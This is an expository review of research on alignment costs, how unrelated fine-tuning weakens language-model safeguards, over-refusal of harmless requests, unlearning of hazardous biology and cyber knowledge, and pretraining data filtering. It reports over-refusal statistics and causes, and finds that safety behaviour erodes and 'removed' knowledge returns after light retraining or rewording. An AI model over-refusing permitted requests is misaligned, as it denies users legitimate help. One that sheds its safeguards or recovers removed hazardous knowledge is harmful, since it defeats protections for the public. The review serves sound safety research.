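*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that this training made small models perform much worse but brought larger ones gains it calls "alignment bonuses". After the training, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher when their prompts contained no solved examples, and about the same when they did. Models already trained on code also became better at programming.

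The difference between the two kinds of prompt suggests that alignment training made existing knowledge easier to use. A base model needs examples to identify the task, while a model trained to follow instructions can often do without them. The bonus probably came more from helpfulness training than from harmlessness training. Similarly, *CONGRAD* (2025) found slightly higher scores after preference training in several languages and attributed them to better instruction following.

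Small models can get worse without any change to their weights. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, adding a prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest. The extra text may have confused the small models, so not every loss called an alignment tax is forgetting.

### How unrelated training weakens safeguards

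In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a safe model can weaken its safeguards, even when the new data is harmless and nobody intends it. Reasoning training seems to have this effect too. Huang, Hu and colleagues tested three reasoning models made from the same Qwen model by different kinds of reasoning training. The original model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the test questions, and the reasoning models gave them to 29.5%, 50.7% and 60.4%.

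At least some of the lost safety was probably suppressed rather than erased. Xie and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to make a reasoning model effective at refusing harmful requests. Ten examples can hardly teach a model everything people consider dangerous, so it must already have known much of this. But the examples might have taught it to refuse anything that sounds suspicious, which takes less knowledge. The result would be stronger evidence of suppression if the model also answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

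Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyze two ways for a developer to protect safety while teaching something new. In the first, the developer mixes in safety examples and gives them a weight λ, minimizing

loss on the new task + λ × loss on the safety examples.

Developers often don't have the original safety data and must use a substitute. The paper proves that the model stays closer to its original safe behavior when λ is large and when the substitute has similar prompts and answers to the original. It also proves a limit on the cost to the new task, compared with the best result possible:

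cost ≤ λ × the sum over shared prompts x of p(x) × KL(safe answers to x ‖ new-task answers to x).

Here p(x) is how often prompt x occurs in the safety data. Suppose λ is 1, prompts that make up 10% of the safety data also appear in the new task, and the two datasets' answers to those prompts have a KL divergence of 2. Safety training can then add at most 1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the new task's loss. If the datasets share no prompts, it adds nothing to that loss.

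In this theorem, tradeoffs arise only from conflicting demands, meaning prompts that call for two different answers. The theorem excludes the other mechanisms by assuming that the model has enough capacity to learn both sets of answers and that training finds the best possible weights. The proof also counts prompts as shared only if they are identical, and two collections of ordinary text contain few identical prompts. In practice, a model also responds alike to similar prompts, so tradeoffs can arise where the theorem gives none.

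The second strategy uses no safety data and keeps the weights within a distance ε of the original model. If the safety loss changes by no more than L per unit of distance in that region, it can rise by at most Lε. A model whose safety loss rises steeply near its original weights can therefore lose its safeguards after a small change in those weights, and this is the part of the theory that describes overwriting.

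Chen, Shen and colleagues tested their results on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. As the theory predicts, a substitute dataset preserved the earlier behavior better when its answers came from the same model as the original answers. Teaching the model to edit code involved less of a trade-off than teaching it to follow general instructions, which overlapped more with the protected data. However, their "safety" dataset was Orca, a collection of summarizing and reasoning tasks, so the experiments show how well a model keeps its earlier training but not whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

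### Incoherent models can look safe or unsafe

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that many studies of how fine-tuning reduces safety chose their training settings arbitrarily. A developer would normally choose the settings that work best for the new task. The researchers fine-tuned four models on harmless data and measured accuracy on the new task, the coherence of the models' writing, and responses to 1,840 unsafe prompts. The table shows the change in accuracy and in the percentage of answers judged harmful, at the settings that gave the highest accuracy.

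| Training data | Llama 8B: accuracy | Llama 8B: harmful | Qwen 8B: accuracy | Qwen 8B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 45.9 → 68.5 | 5.1 → 6.9 | 44.4 → 76.8 | 6.8 → 7.0 |
| Science, with reasoning | 48.1 → 74.1 | 5.1 → 3.6 | 23.7 → 77.7 | 6.8 → 5.7 |
| Science, multiple choice | 76.4 → 85.6 | 5.1 → 6.5 | 86.4 → 91.0 | 6.8 → 35.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 72.0 → 90.8 | 5.1 → 7.8 | 87.3 → 91.3 | 6.8 → 7.1 |

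Most of the changes are small, and two are improvements. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data and then less common again, so a study that stops early could overstate the loss of safety a developer would end up with.

The jump to 35.8% is misleading. Multiple-choice training had taught the Qwen models to reply with a single letter, and they often did this even when asked for something dangerous. The researchers scored the replies with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize unsafe conversations. It labeled many of the single-letter replies unsafe, even though a reply of "C" can't help anyone do harm. Llama Guard had probably seen few conversations like these in its own training.

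Incoherent answers can raise or lower a model's measured harmfulness. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 dangerous questions. After fine-tuning, it answers half of the questions with a stray letter and the other half as before, so about 5 of its answers are harmful. If the judge flags 60% of the letters as harmful, it will report 35 harmful answers, and the model will seem to have lost its safeguards. If it flags none of them, it will report 5, and the model will seem safer only because half of its answers are now meaningless.

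A model can also look safer because it has become less competent. In an example from Huang, Hu and colleagues, s1.1-32B correctly answered a question about a Spanish swear word. After training on SafeChain, the model still tried to answer but no longer found the right word. A judge that checks whether a harmful answer is correct could count the wrong answer as an improvement in safety.

Safety results depend on the test used, even when the model's answers are coherent. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. Scoring whether the model complied will also give different results from scoring whether its answer was harmful, because a model can respond to a dangerous question by explaining the risks.

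Vishnubhotla and colleagues then tried SafeLoRA, a method for preserving safety during fine-tuning. With the safest settings, the Llama model trained on mathematics gave harmful answers 2.5% of the time instead of 6.9%, but its accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. With other settings, it gave harmful answers 3.2% of the time with an accuracy of 67.8%, keeping most of the safety gain while losing less than one point of accuracy. For the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, SafeLoRA improved both measures on mathematics but worsened both on science.

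### Which costs are avoidable?

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) distinguishes forgetting abilities learned in pretraining from conflicts between alignment goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The evidence supports this distinction, but two kinds of refusal also need to be separated.

| Cost | Most likely mechanism | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse reading, translation or mathematics after safety training | Overwriting, with some suppression | Replay, gentler training, safety data in the model's own words |
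| Weaker safeguards after unrelated training | Suppression, with some overwriting | A few safety examples in the new training data |
| Refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | A rule that spreads too far | Better training examples, a more capable model |
| Refusing an honest user whose request a dishonest one could also send | Conflicting demands | More information about the user, or a partial answer |

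If lost skills are a matter of overwriting, replay should restore them. In InstructGPT, the best test of this, replay recovered most or all of the performance lost during reinforcement learning when the prompt included examples. Lin, Lin and colleagues found that averaging worked better than replay, but averaging also undoes changes to the weights, so their result doesn't point to a different cause. The prediction is less certain for mathematics. Huang, Hu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues reported the largest losses, after training on safety data without mixing in mathematics problems. Rewriting the data recovered much of the loss, which shows that it was avoidable, but not whether replay would recover the rest.

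Refusing harmless requests, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program, is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the source of that example, notes that strengthening safety training can make a model refuse more harmless requests along with the dangerous ones. If this were purely due to conflicting demands, larger models would over-refuse just as much as small ones.

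But the two demands conflict only if the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose it gives each request a danger score and refuses everything above a cutoff. The scores of harmful requests and of harmless lookalikes each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the two curves are identical, a model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests must also refuse 95% of the harmless ones. If their averages are 2 apart, it must refuse 36% of the harmless ones, and if they are 4 apart, only 1%. A model that gets better at distinguishing the two kinds of request can therefore reduce over-refusal without becoming less safe.

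An experiment with models that accept images is consistent with this. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) attached a blank image to harmless requests, and the models refused more of those that sounded slightly dangerous but no more of the neutral ones. The image seems to have lowered the threshold for refusal, which affects only requests that were already near it. A blank image contains no information about the user's intentions, so the extra refusals can't be necessary for safety.

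The wording of the training data also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divided the answers in safety datasets into a stock refusal, such as an apology, and the reason for refusing. A Llama model trained on both parts refused dangerous requests and harmless ones that resembled them. When trained on the reasons alone, it still refused the dangerous requests but answered harmless ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. The paper concludes that stock refusals teach a model to react to superficial cues. Removing them from the training data fixed this without requiring a larger model.

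The evidence on size also counts against the prediction, although it is old and indirect. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness that eased with larger preference models, the models that score answers during training. Larger preference models did better on both goals at once and depended less on the proportions of helpful and harmless examples. A direct test would give models of several sizes the same safety training, match them on how many harmful requests they refuse, and compare how often they refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

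Refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones is therefore mostly a case of a useful rule applied too broadly, like readers' trouble with mirrored pictures. Over-refusal should persist with scale only when the wording can't reveal the user's intentions, as with the nurse and the poisoner. A developer can reduce the conflict by giving the model more context or by allowing answers between full help and refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe a move toward training models to give such intermediate answers, which explain the dangers and give general information but leave out details that someone could use to cause harm.

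## What else is lost when a model is made to forget something?

Ordinary fine-tuning damages old abilities by accident, whereas in unlearning a developer damages one deliberately. It is hard to keep that damage from spreading to other abilities. The developer uses two collections of text, a forget set that shows what the model should lose and a retain set that shows what it should keep.

Unlearning first attracted interest as a way to comply with privacy law. In a privacy case, the forget set contains exactly the records to delete. The ideal result is the model that training without those records would have produced. When the aim is to remove a dangerous ability, the forget set is only a sample of what the model should forget. A collection of papers on pathogens has to represent everything the model knows that could help someone build a weapon, including facts it learned elsewhere. Someone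 also has to draw the line between the dangerous subject and ordinary biology.

### How unlearning methods work

The simplest methods run training backwards. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, so the model gives the words in those texts lower probabilities. A common version, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set and minimizes

loss on the retain set − loss on the forget set.

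The subtracted loss has no upper limit, so the method can keep raising it after the knowledge is gone. A model trained without any text about anthrax would give the right word a low probability, but not as low as one in a billion. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, therefore stop unlearning soon after the loss passes that of a model trained without the subject. They argue that a further rise in loss reflects damage to the model, not more knowledge being removed.

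Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activity instead. Let h(x) be the activity of one chosen layer when the model reads a text x, and h₀(x) the activity of the same layer in a frozen copy of the original model. RMU picks a random direction u and minimizes

‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

where x_f comes from the forget set and x_r from the retain set. The first term replaces the activity on unwanted text with a meaningless signal of strength c, which later layers can't use. The second term holds the activity on other text where it was, and α sets how much that matters. Only weights in the chosen layer and the two before it change.

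*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach, at first under the name CUT. The early version compared the model's activity on prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", then pushed the activity on unwanted text from expert toward novice rather than in a random direction.

### Why neighboring knowledge suffers

Deleting one direction also weakens every concept that overlaps with it. The loss is the square of the cosine between them, so a concept loses 9% at a cosine of 0.3 and 64% at 0.8. A whole subject covers many directions, and the losses add up. Deleting ten perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of 0.3 with a concept removes 90% of it. Unrelated concepts are weakened too, since deleting 50 directions from a layer with 1,000 dimensions removes, on average, 5% of a concept that points in a random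 direction. Test scores may not fall by the same percentages, because later layers may still detect a weakened signal.

Most unlearning methods don't delete directions outright, but Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, proved that gradient ascent produces the same pattern in a simple linear model. Raising the error on one deleted example x_f moves the weights along x_f. The prediction for another example x_q then shifts in proportion to x_q · x_f. Since the loss is the squared error, the extra loss on x_q, compared with a model retrained without the deleted example, is on average about

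C (x_q · x_f)².

C is the same for every x_q, so the damage to a neighbor with a cosine of 0.8 is about seven times the damage to one with a cosine of 0.3. C also grows quickly, because each step multiplies the error on the deleted example by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.1, the error is nearly seven times as large after 20 steps.

Dolgova and Stich then made an image classifier forget half of its training pictures of couches. The other half stayed in the training data, so the classifier should still have recognized couches about as well as one retrained without the forgotten half. The table gives accuracy on new pictures, in percent.

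| Method | All 100 categories | Couches |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the deleted pictures | 72.1 | 49.6 |
| Subtracting the pictures' estimated influence on the weights | 71.5 | 32.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 31.0 |
| Training on random labels for the deleted pictures | 67.9 | 50.2 |
| Training on labels from a "local teacher" | 70.8 | 43.0 |

Subtracting the estimated influence barely lowered overall accuracy, but the network lost more than a third of its ability to recognize couches. Random labels preserved that ability but lowered overall accuracy. The researchers' own remedy is the local teacher, a small network trained only on the kept pictures most similar to the deleted ones. Its labels are closer to those a retrained network would produce, so they impair recognition of those similar pictures less than gradient ascent does.

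Replaying the retain set can protect only the neighbors that its examples cover. In another simple model, Dolgova and Stich proved that training on every retained example can restore the right answers on those examples while leaving errors on new inputs that overlap with the deleted ones.

### How far the damage spreads in language models

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions test knowledge close to hazardous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive material. The researchers used CUT to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, and compared it with older methods such as LLMU, which relies on gradient ascent. Guessing scores 25% on every test in the table except MT-Bench, which grades conversation from 1 to 10.

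| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr 7B, after LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr 7B, after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Yi 34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| Yi 34B, after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

CUT brought the hazardous scores close to guessing and lowered the smaller model, Zephyr, by only 1.5 points on MMLU. But MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if one fell by 25 points and the others held steady, the average over subjects would fall by less than half a point. The results by subject show that Zephyr kept its college biology and computer science but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia, which did little to help the model separate hazardous virology from the rest of the subject.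 Li and colleagues had collected retain sets on ordinary biology and computing, but found that unlearning worked better without them, since training on text too close to the hazardous material can restore the knowledge being removed. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

Another benchmark, *MUSE* (2024), tests whether models can forget particular news articles and books. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) lists MUSE's six criteria. The model should not reproduce the deleted text, show knowledge of its contents or reveal that it was in the training data, and it should still perform well on the retain set. The method should also handle larger forget sets and repeated deletion requests. Only the retain-set criterion measures side effects, and an average over that set can hide a concentrated loss,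 as an MMLU score can.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how damage changes with distance from the target in *RippleBench*. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, used a separate model to rank Wikipedia articles by similarity to each topic, and generated more than 350,000 questions from the articles. Then they tested Llama 3 8B before and after applying each of eight unlearning methods. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target, and accuracy recovered with distance for nearly all of them. Gradient difference and TAR caused steep losses at every distance. The original model did well at every distance, so weaker starting knowledge is unlikely to explain the larger losses near the target. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had reported minimal losses.

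The pattern of damage seems to depend more on the method than on the model. One method, ELM, produced nearly identical curves in models from four families, the largest with 34 billion parameters. If a lack of capacity caused the damage, the largest model should have suffered less.

Rinberg and colleagues also found that the models did much better on questions about topics close to the target than on the WMDP questions. Unlearning can therefore be too broad and too narrow at once, weakening harmless knowledge some distance from the target while leaving much of the knowledge close to it. Some of the gap in scores may exist because the questions made from Wikipedia articles were easier than the ones experts wrote for WMDP.

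Other work also suggests that the damage is concentrated. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that a model's answers to retained questions changed more when its internal activity on those questions was closer to its activity on the forget set. *RA$^2$* (2026) found that a model may answer a harmless question correctly but fail when a phrase related to biology comes before it. In such cases the model retained the answer, but the context triggered the scrambling. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) trained a second model to write prompts that an unlearned model answers badly, and found gaps that standard benchmarks miss. This kind of search doesn't measure how often users would run into those gaps. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to predict, before any unlearning, which forget sets will cause collateral damage.

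To make a model forget a fact, it can be necessary to remove related facts as well. If a model knows who someone's father is and who that man's father is, it can still work out who the person's grandfather is after that fact has been removed. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counted a fact as removed only if the model could no longer deduce it, which could require removing more than ten other facts. None of the four methods it tested removed at least 80% of the necessary facts while keeping at least 80% accuracy on the rest. Accuracy fell more on other family relationships than on unrelated biographical facts, as one would expect if unlearning does more damage to facts that are similar to the target.

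### Does overlap cause the damage?

Similar subjects share vocabulary and sources as well as internal directions, so the distance curves can't prove that overlap inside the network causes the other losses. Wybitul and colleagues changed the network and kept the data and unlearning methods the same.

The researchers trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved a few weights for biology: one of 32 attention heads, which pass information between words, and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units. When a model trained on a biology article, only the reserved weights changed. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so the model had to process those articles without them. They trained one model this way throughout, four for part of their training, and one not at all. The longer a model trained this way, the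 less its internal activity on biology overlapped with its activity on other subjects.

The researchers then unlearned biology from each model and compared the damage to other subjects at the same rise in biology loss. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the model with ordinary training had roughly four times as much damage as the models that kept biology most separate. With a third method, weight divergence regularization, it had only about 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are closest to biology, were damaged more than the other subjects. The separated models also did better on these three subjects with two of the methods, though the results for RMU were less clear.

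This is the best evidence so far that overlap causes some of the damage. It isn't conclusive, because the special training also concentrated the models' knowledge of biology in a few weights, and concentrated knowledge may be easier to remove without harming the rest. The models were also very small by current standards.

### Hidden or removed?

Li and colleagues had some evidence that their method did more than hide knowledge. Linear probes recovered hardly any of it from the model's activity, and an automated search for prompts failed to bring it back. But information can remain in the weights even when a probe fails to find it, and later tests found that it often did.

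*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) found that a little further training returned accuracy on removed knowledge close to its original level. The test questions covered facts not in that training, so the models had kept most of the information. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that even training on unrelated data almost completely restored the original performance after unlearning with RMU and LLMU. In some cases, rewording the questions raised accuracy more than tenfold.

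A model can behave as if it has forgotten something and still retain some of it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean text and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable, which is the best behavior an unlearning method could achieve. Yet the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, so traces of Korean must have remained in its weights.

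A method may therefore have few side effects because it removed little. In the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, for example, RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to other subjects as weight divergence regularization, which was designed to make removal last. RMU is also among the easier methods to reverse. An unlearned model's MMLU score shows how much damage hiding knowledge does to other subjects. Actually removing the knowledge might do more, because it would have to change weights that those subjects also use.

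Severe side effects don't guarantee that unlearning has removed the target knowledge. In the 2024 retraining tests, that knowledge came back even after unlearning so strong that the model lost much of its other knowledge.

### Acting earlier

A developer can avoid removing knowledge from a model by never teaching it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of a pretraining collection. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A more selective filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could clear them. Other text replaced what was removed, so the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

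Filtering whole documents removes harmless sentences along with harmful ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and ordinary biology as the related knowledge to preserve. A news report on the war in Syria could stay in the training data with only its sentence about a skin disease blanked out.

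Both kinds of filter depend on recognizing the unwanted text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed confining unwanted knowledge to a reserved set of weights during training and deleting those weights afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with the training rules that Wybitul and colleagues later borrowed. The main advantage is that knowledge from unwanted text the labels miss tends to end up in the reserved weights anyway. In one test, a 64-million-parameter model was trained on 144 million tokens of Spanish that no one had labeled as Spanish. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, its Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model's would be after training on fewer than a million tokens of Spanish.

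Distillation trains one network to match the outputs of another. Lee and colleagues first unlearned a subject with an ordinary method, then distilled the result into a fresh network. The fresh network learned the behavior that the unlearned model showed but had no access to what its weights still hid. Since training from scratch is expensive, they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

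starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise.

Here α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. A higher α generally made the removal last longer but required more training to repair the model.

The table compares the costs. Durability is how much retraining it took to bring the knowledge back.

| Approach | Parameters | Cost to other abilities | Durability |
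|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | None observed on unrelated tests | Held for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as earlier safeguards |
| Filtering tokens (Rathi and Radford) | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Slightly worse at biology, no change in other subjects | 13 times as much retraining as RMU in the largest model |
| Confining to chosen weights (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | About 5% more compute for the same general performance, and worse on subjects next to biology | 7 times as much retraining as RMU |
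| Unlearning, then distilling (Lee and colleagues) | 100 million and 2 billion | MMLU 4.88% lower in the larger model | Up to that of perfect filtering in the small model, with a smaller gain in the larger one |

In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The model unlearned with RMU caught up with an ordinary model after 13 million tokens of biology, while the one with the deleted weights needed 92 million. That is two-thirds of the biology in the original data, so this model was largely learning the subject from the beginning.

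However, durability figures from different studies are not comparable. *DETER* (2026) also removed medicine from the training data, and its largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, caught up with an unfiltered one after only 100,000 tokens of medical papers. Part of that progress may have come from learning the style of such papers, which are rare in ordinary web text. The paper's own method filters the data and also raises the loss on medical text throughout pretraining. This made relearning take about 20 times as long, but it also made the model worse at biology. Raising the loss only on medical words reduced that damage but made the removal less durable, so the trade-off between protecting related knowledge and removing the target can appear even when the removal happens during pretraining.

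Lee and colleagues distilled the larger model on only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining had used, and they suspect that longer training would recover more of the lost MMLU score. With the small models, their method matched the durability of perfect filtering and used 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining.

### Does filtering only move the cost?

Filtering the training data avoids overwriting because the network never learns the unwanted knowledge. It can even improve performance on distant subjects. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, models trained without biology were slightly better than the unfiltered model at culture, geography and history, because they spent the same number of training steps on the remaining text.

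Removing only the biology articles from the training data raised the loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science, even though all the articles on those subjects stayed in. Learning biology evidently helps a model with these related subjects. The filtered model did worse because it missed that help, not because of interference, though either would be a problem for someone who needs the model for medicine.

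The 6.9-billion-parameter models show less of this loss, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't test the subjects where it was most likely. They measured knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap too much with the target. Their classifier also flagged many harmless documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, when it was set to catch 98% of the documents relevant to the target, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

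Still, a developer has more control over what a filter removes than over how knowledge overlaps inside a trained network. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters using stricter and looser filters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less harm to the models' knowledge of biology than filtering documents. The advantage of token filtering also grew with model size. Their largest token-filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering.

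The choice of filter also affected later safety training. When Rathi and Radford taught these models to decline medical questions and answer others, the document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A model trained on data with the medical tokens removed learned to tell the two apart better than the unfiltered model did.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This is a weakness in the safeguard, but it also suggests that filtering left the general ability to read and reason about biology intact. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles internal activity much as RMU does, prevented the models from using such passages. Given the failures that *RA$^2$* found on harmless prompts, circuit breaking might also interfere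 when a student asks about an ordinary paper.

Developers of biological models already accept the loss of some useful knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that ESM3-open was trained without many viral proteins. A virologist working on a vaccine probably loses some help, as does anyone planning an attack. Confining the knowledge to chosen weights is one way to keep that help available to researchers, because a single training run then produces two models, one complete and one with those weights deleted. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving the complete model to trusted researchers and the other to everyone else.

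## Do large models trade one skill for another?

Fine-tuning and unlearning change a model that has already learned its skills. Developers also have to decide what goes into the original training data, from which the model learns languages, code, mathematics and everything else together. If a model writes worse prose after its developer doubles the share of code in that data, the cause could be a shortage of any of three things.

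A model that is good at code but weak at prose may have too few parameters for both skills, which is capacity competition. Or it may have had too little training on prose because each token of code replaced a token of prose. Longer training would fix that without a larger model. Or its developers may have worked on code and neglected prose, in which case the model could have learned both.

### Many languages in one model

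Researchers have measured this trade-off best for languages, because they can add languages a few at a time and give the same test in each. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of the same size on 7 to 100 languages and tested whether they could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all the languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. They called this the curse of multilinguality.

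The researchers then made the network wider as they added languages. When they increased the width from 768 to 960, a model with 30 languages performed as well as one with 7. A width of 1,152 was not enough for 100 languages, which they attributed to all the models having the same vocabulary size of 150,000 tokens, so that 100 languages had to share as many tokens as 7 did. In another test, a larger vocabulary made a 100-language model more accurate, even though they shrank the rest of the network to keep the number of parameters the same.

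Those results suggest that capacity matters, but they don't separate its effect from that of the amount of text per language. In a training run of fixed length, each new language also leaves less text for the others, and larger models tend to learn more from the same amount of text.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, separated the two effects with 774 training runs, on models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss in each language with the formula

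loss = L∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the cost of a limited model and the third is the cost of limited text.

The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so adding languages has two mild effects. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the second term by about 16% (4^0.11 ≈ 1.16), because the languages compete for the same parameters. It also lowers the third term by about 5%, because the model learns something about each language from text in the others.

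To serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74 ≈ 3.8. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take only slightly more compute, at 4 times the original. The main advantage of a single model is its smaller size, since the four separate models would have almost three times as many parameters in total.

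The formula also supports the prediction that trade-offs shrink as models grow. Compared with a model for one language, the extra loss from sharing parameters is A(K^φ − 1)/N^α, which falls as the number of parameters, N, rises. Longpre and colleagues also saw this penalty shrink with model size in their runs, and found that adding parameters reduced it more than adding text did.

These figures are for a developer who can find enough new text in every language and trains on equal amounts of each. Many languages don't have enough text for this. In the dataset behind the study, Hindi and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as much text as English, so the models were trained on the same pages repeatedly and learned less each time.

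### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also compared models trained on one language with models trained on an even mixture of two. For each pair they asked how much text the bilingual model needed to reach the loss that the monolingual model had reached after 42 billion tokens. The score is

2 − (tokens the bilingual model needed) / (42 billion).

Half of the bilingual model's text is in the other language. If that half neither helps nor hurts, the model needs 84 billion tokens and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the other language hurt the model's learning. The team measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the others from related measurements, covering 38 languages in all.

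Related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay, helped each other most. Sharing a script mattered even more than belonging to the same family. Pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, and French for 16. Urdu and Pashto had scores well below zero with every other language.

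The averages are negative even though the scaling formula shows that training on one language helps with others. The two results are compatible because the score measures the full effect of two languages sharing a model, including competition for its parameters.

One language often helps another without being helped in return. Across all pairs, how much language A helps B is almost uncorrelated with how much B helps A (r = −0.11). French and Spanish help each other about equally, but Chinese and Farsi do not. English helps other languages more than they help it, and it had the largest compute penalty when Longpre and colleagues trained it alongside them.

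Knowing other languages can also help a model only temporarily. A model that had already learned many languages was at first better at a single target language than a model trained on that language from scratch, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues don't explain why. The multilingual model may still have been using some of its capacity for the other languages, or its weights may have been a poor starting point.

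### Code and mathematics

Skills are harder to study than languages because text isn't sorted by skill. A web page about statistics may contain prose, formulas and a program. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) sorted 10 trillion tokens of text into seven kinds, separating pure code from pages that mix code with explanation. They then trained some models on all the text, some on everything except the pure code, and some on everything except the mathematics. The total number of tokens stayed the same, so models trained without one kind of text saw more of all the others.

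The table shows how including each kind of text changed the scores. The changes are presumably relative, so a fall from 10% to 5% would count as −50%.

| Text included | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pure code | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +0.4% |
| Pure code | Competition mathematics (MATH) | −22.6% |
| Pure code | Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | −47.2% |
| Pure code | Common sense (HellaSwag) | −2.4% |
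| Mathematics | Contest programming (CodeForces) | +37.1% |
| Mathematics | Working out what a program does (CruxEval) | −17.3% |
| Mathematics | Common sense (HellaSwag) | −2.9% |

On average, including code lowered the mathematics scores by 14.4%. The same pattern appeared in models of several sizes and designs.

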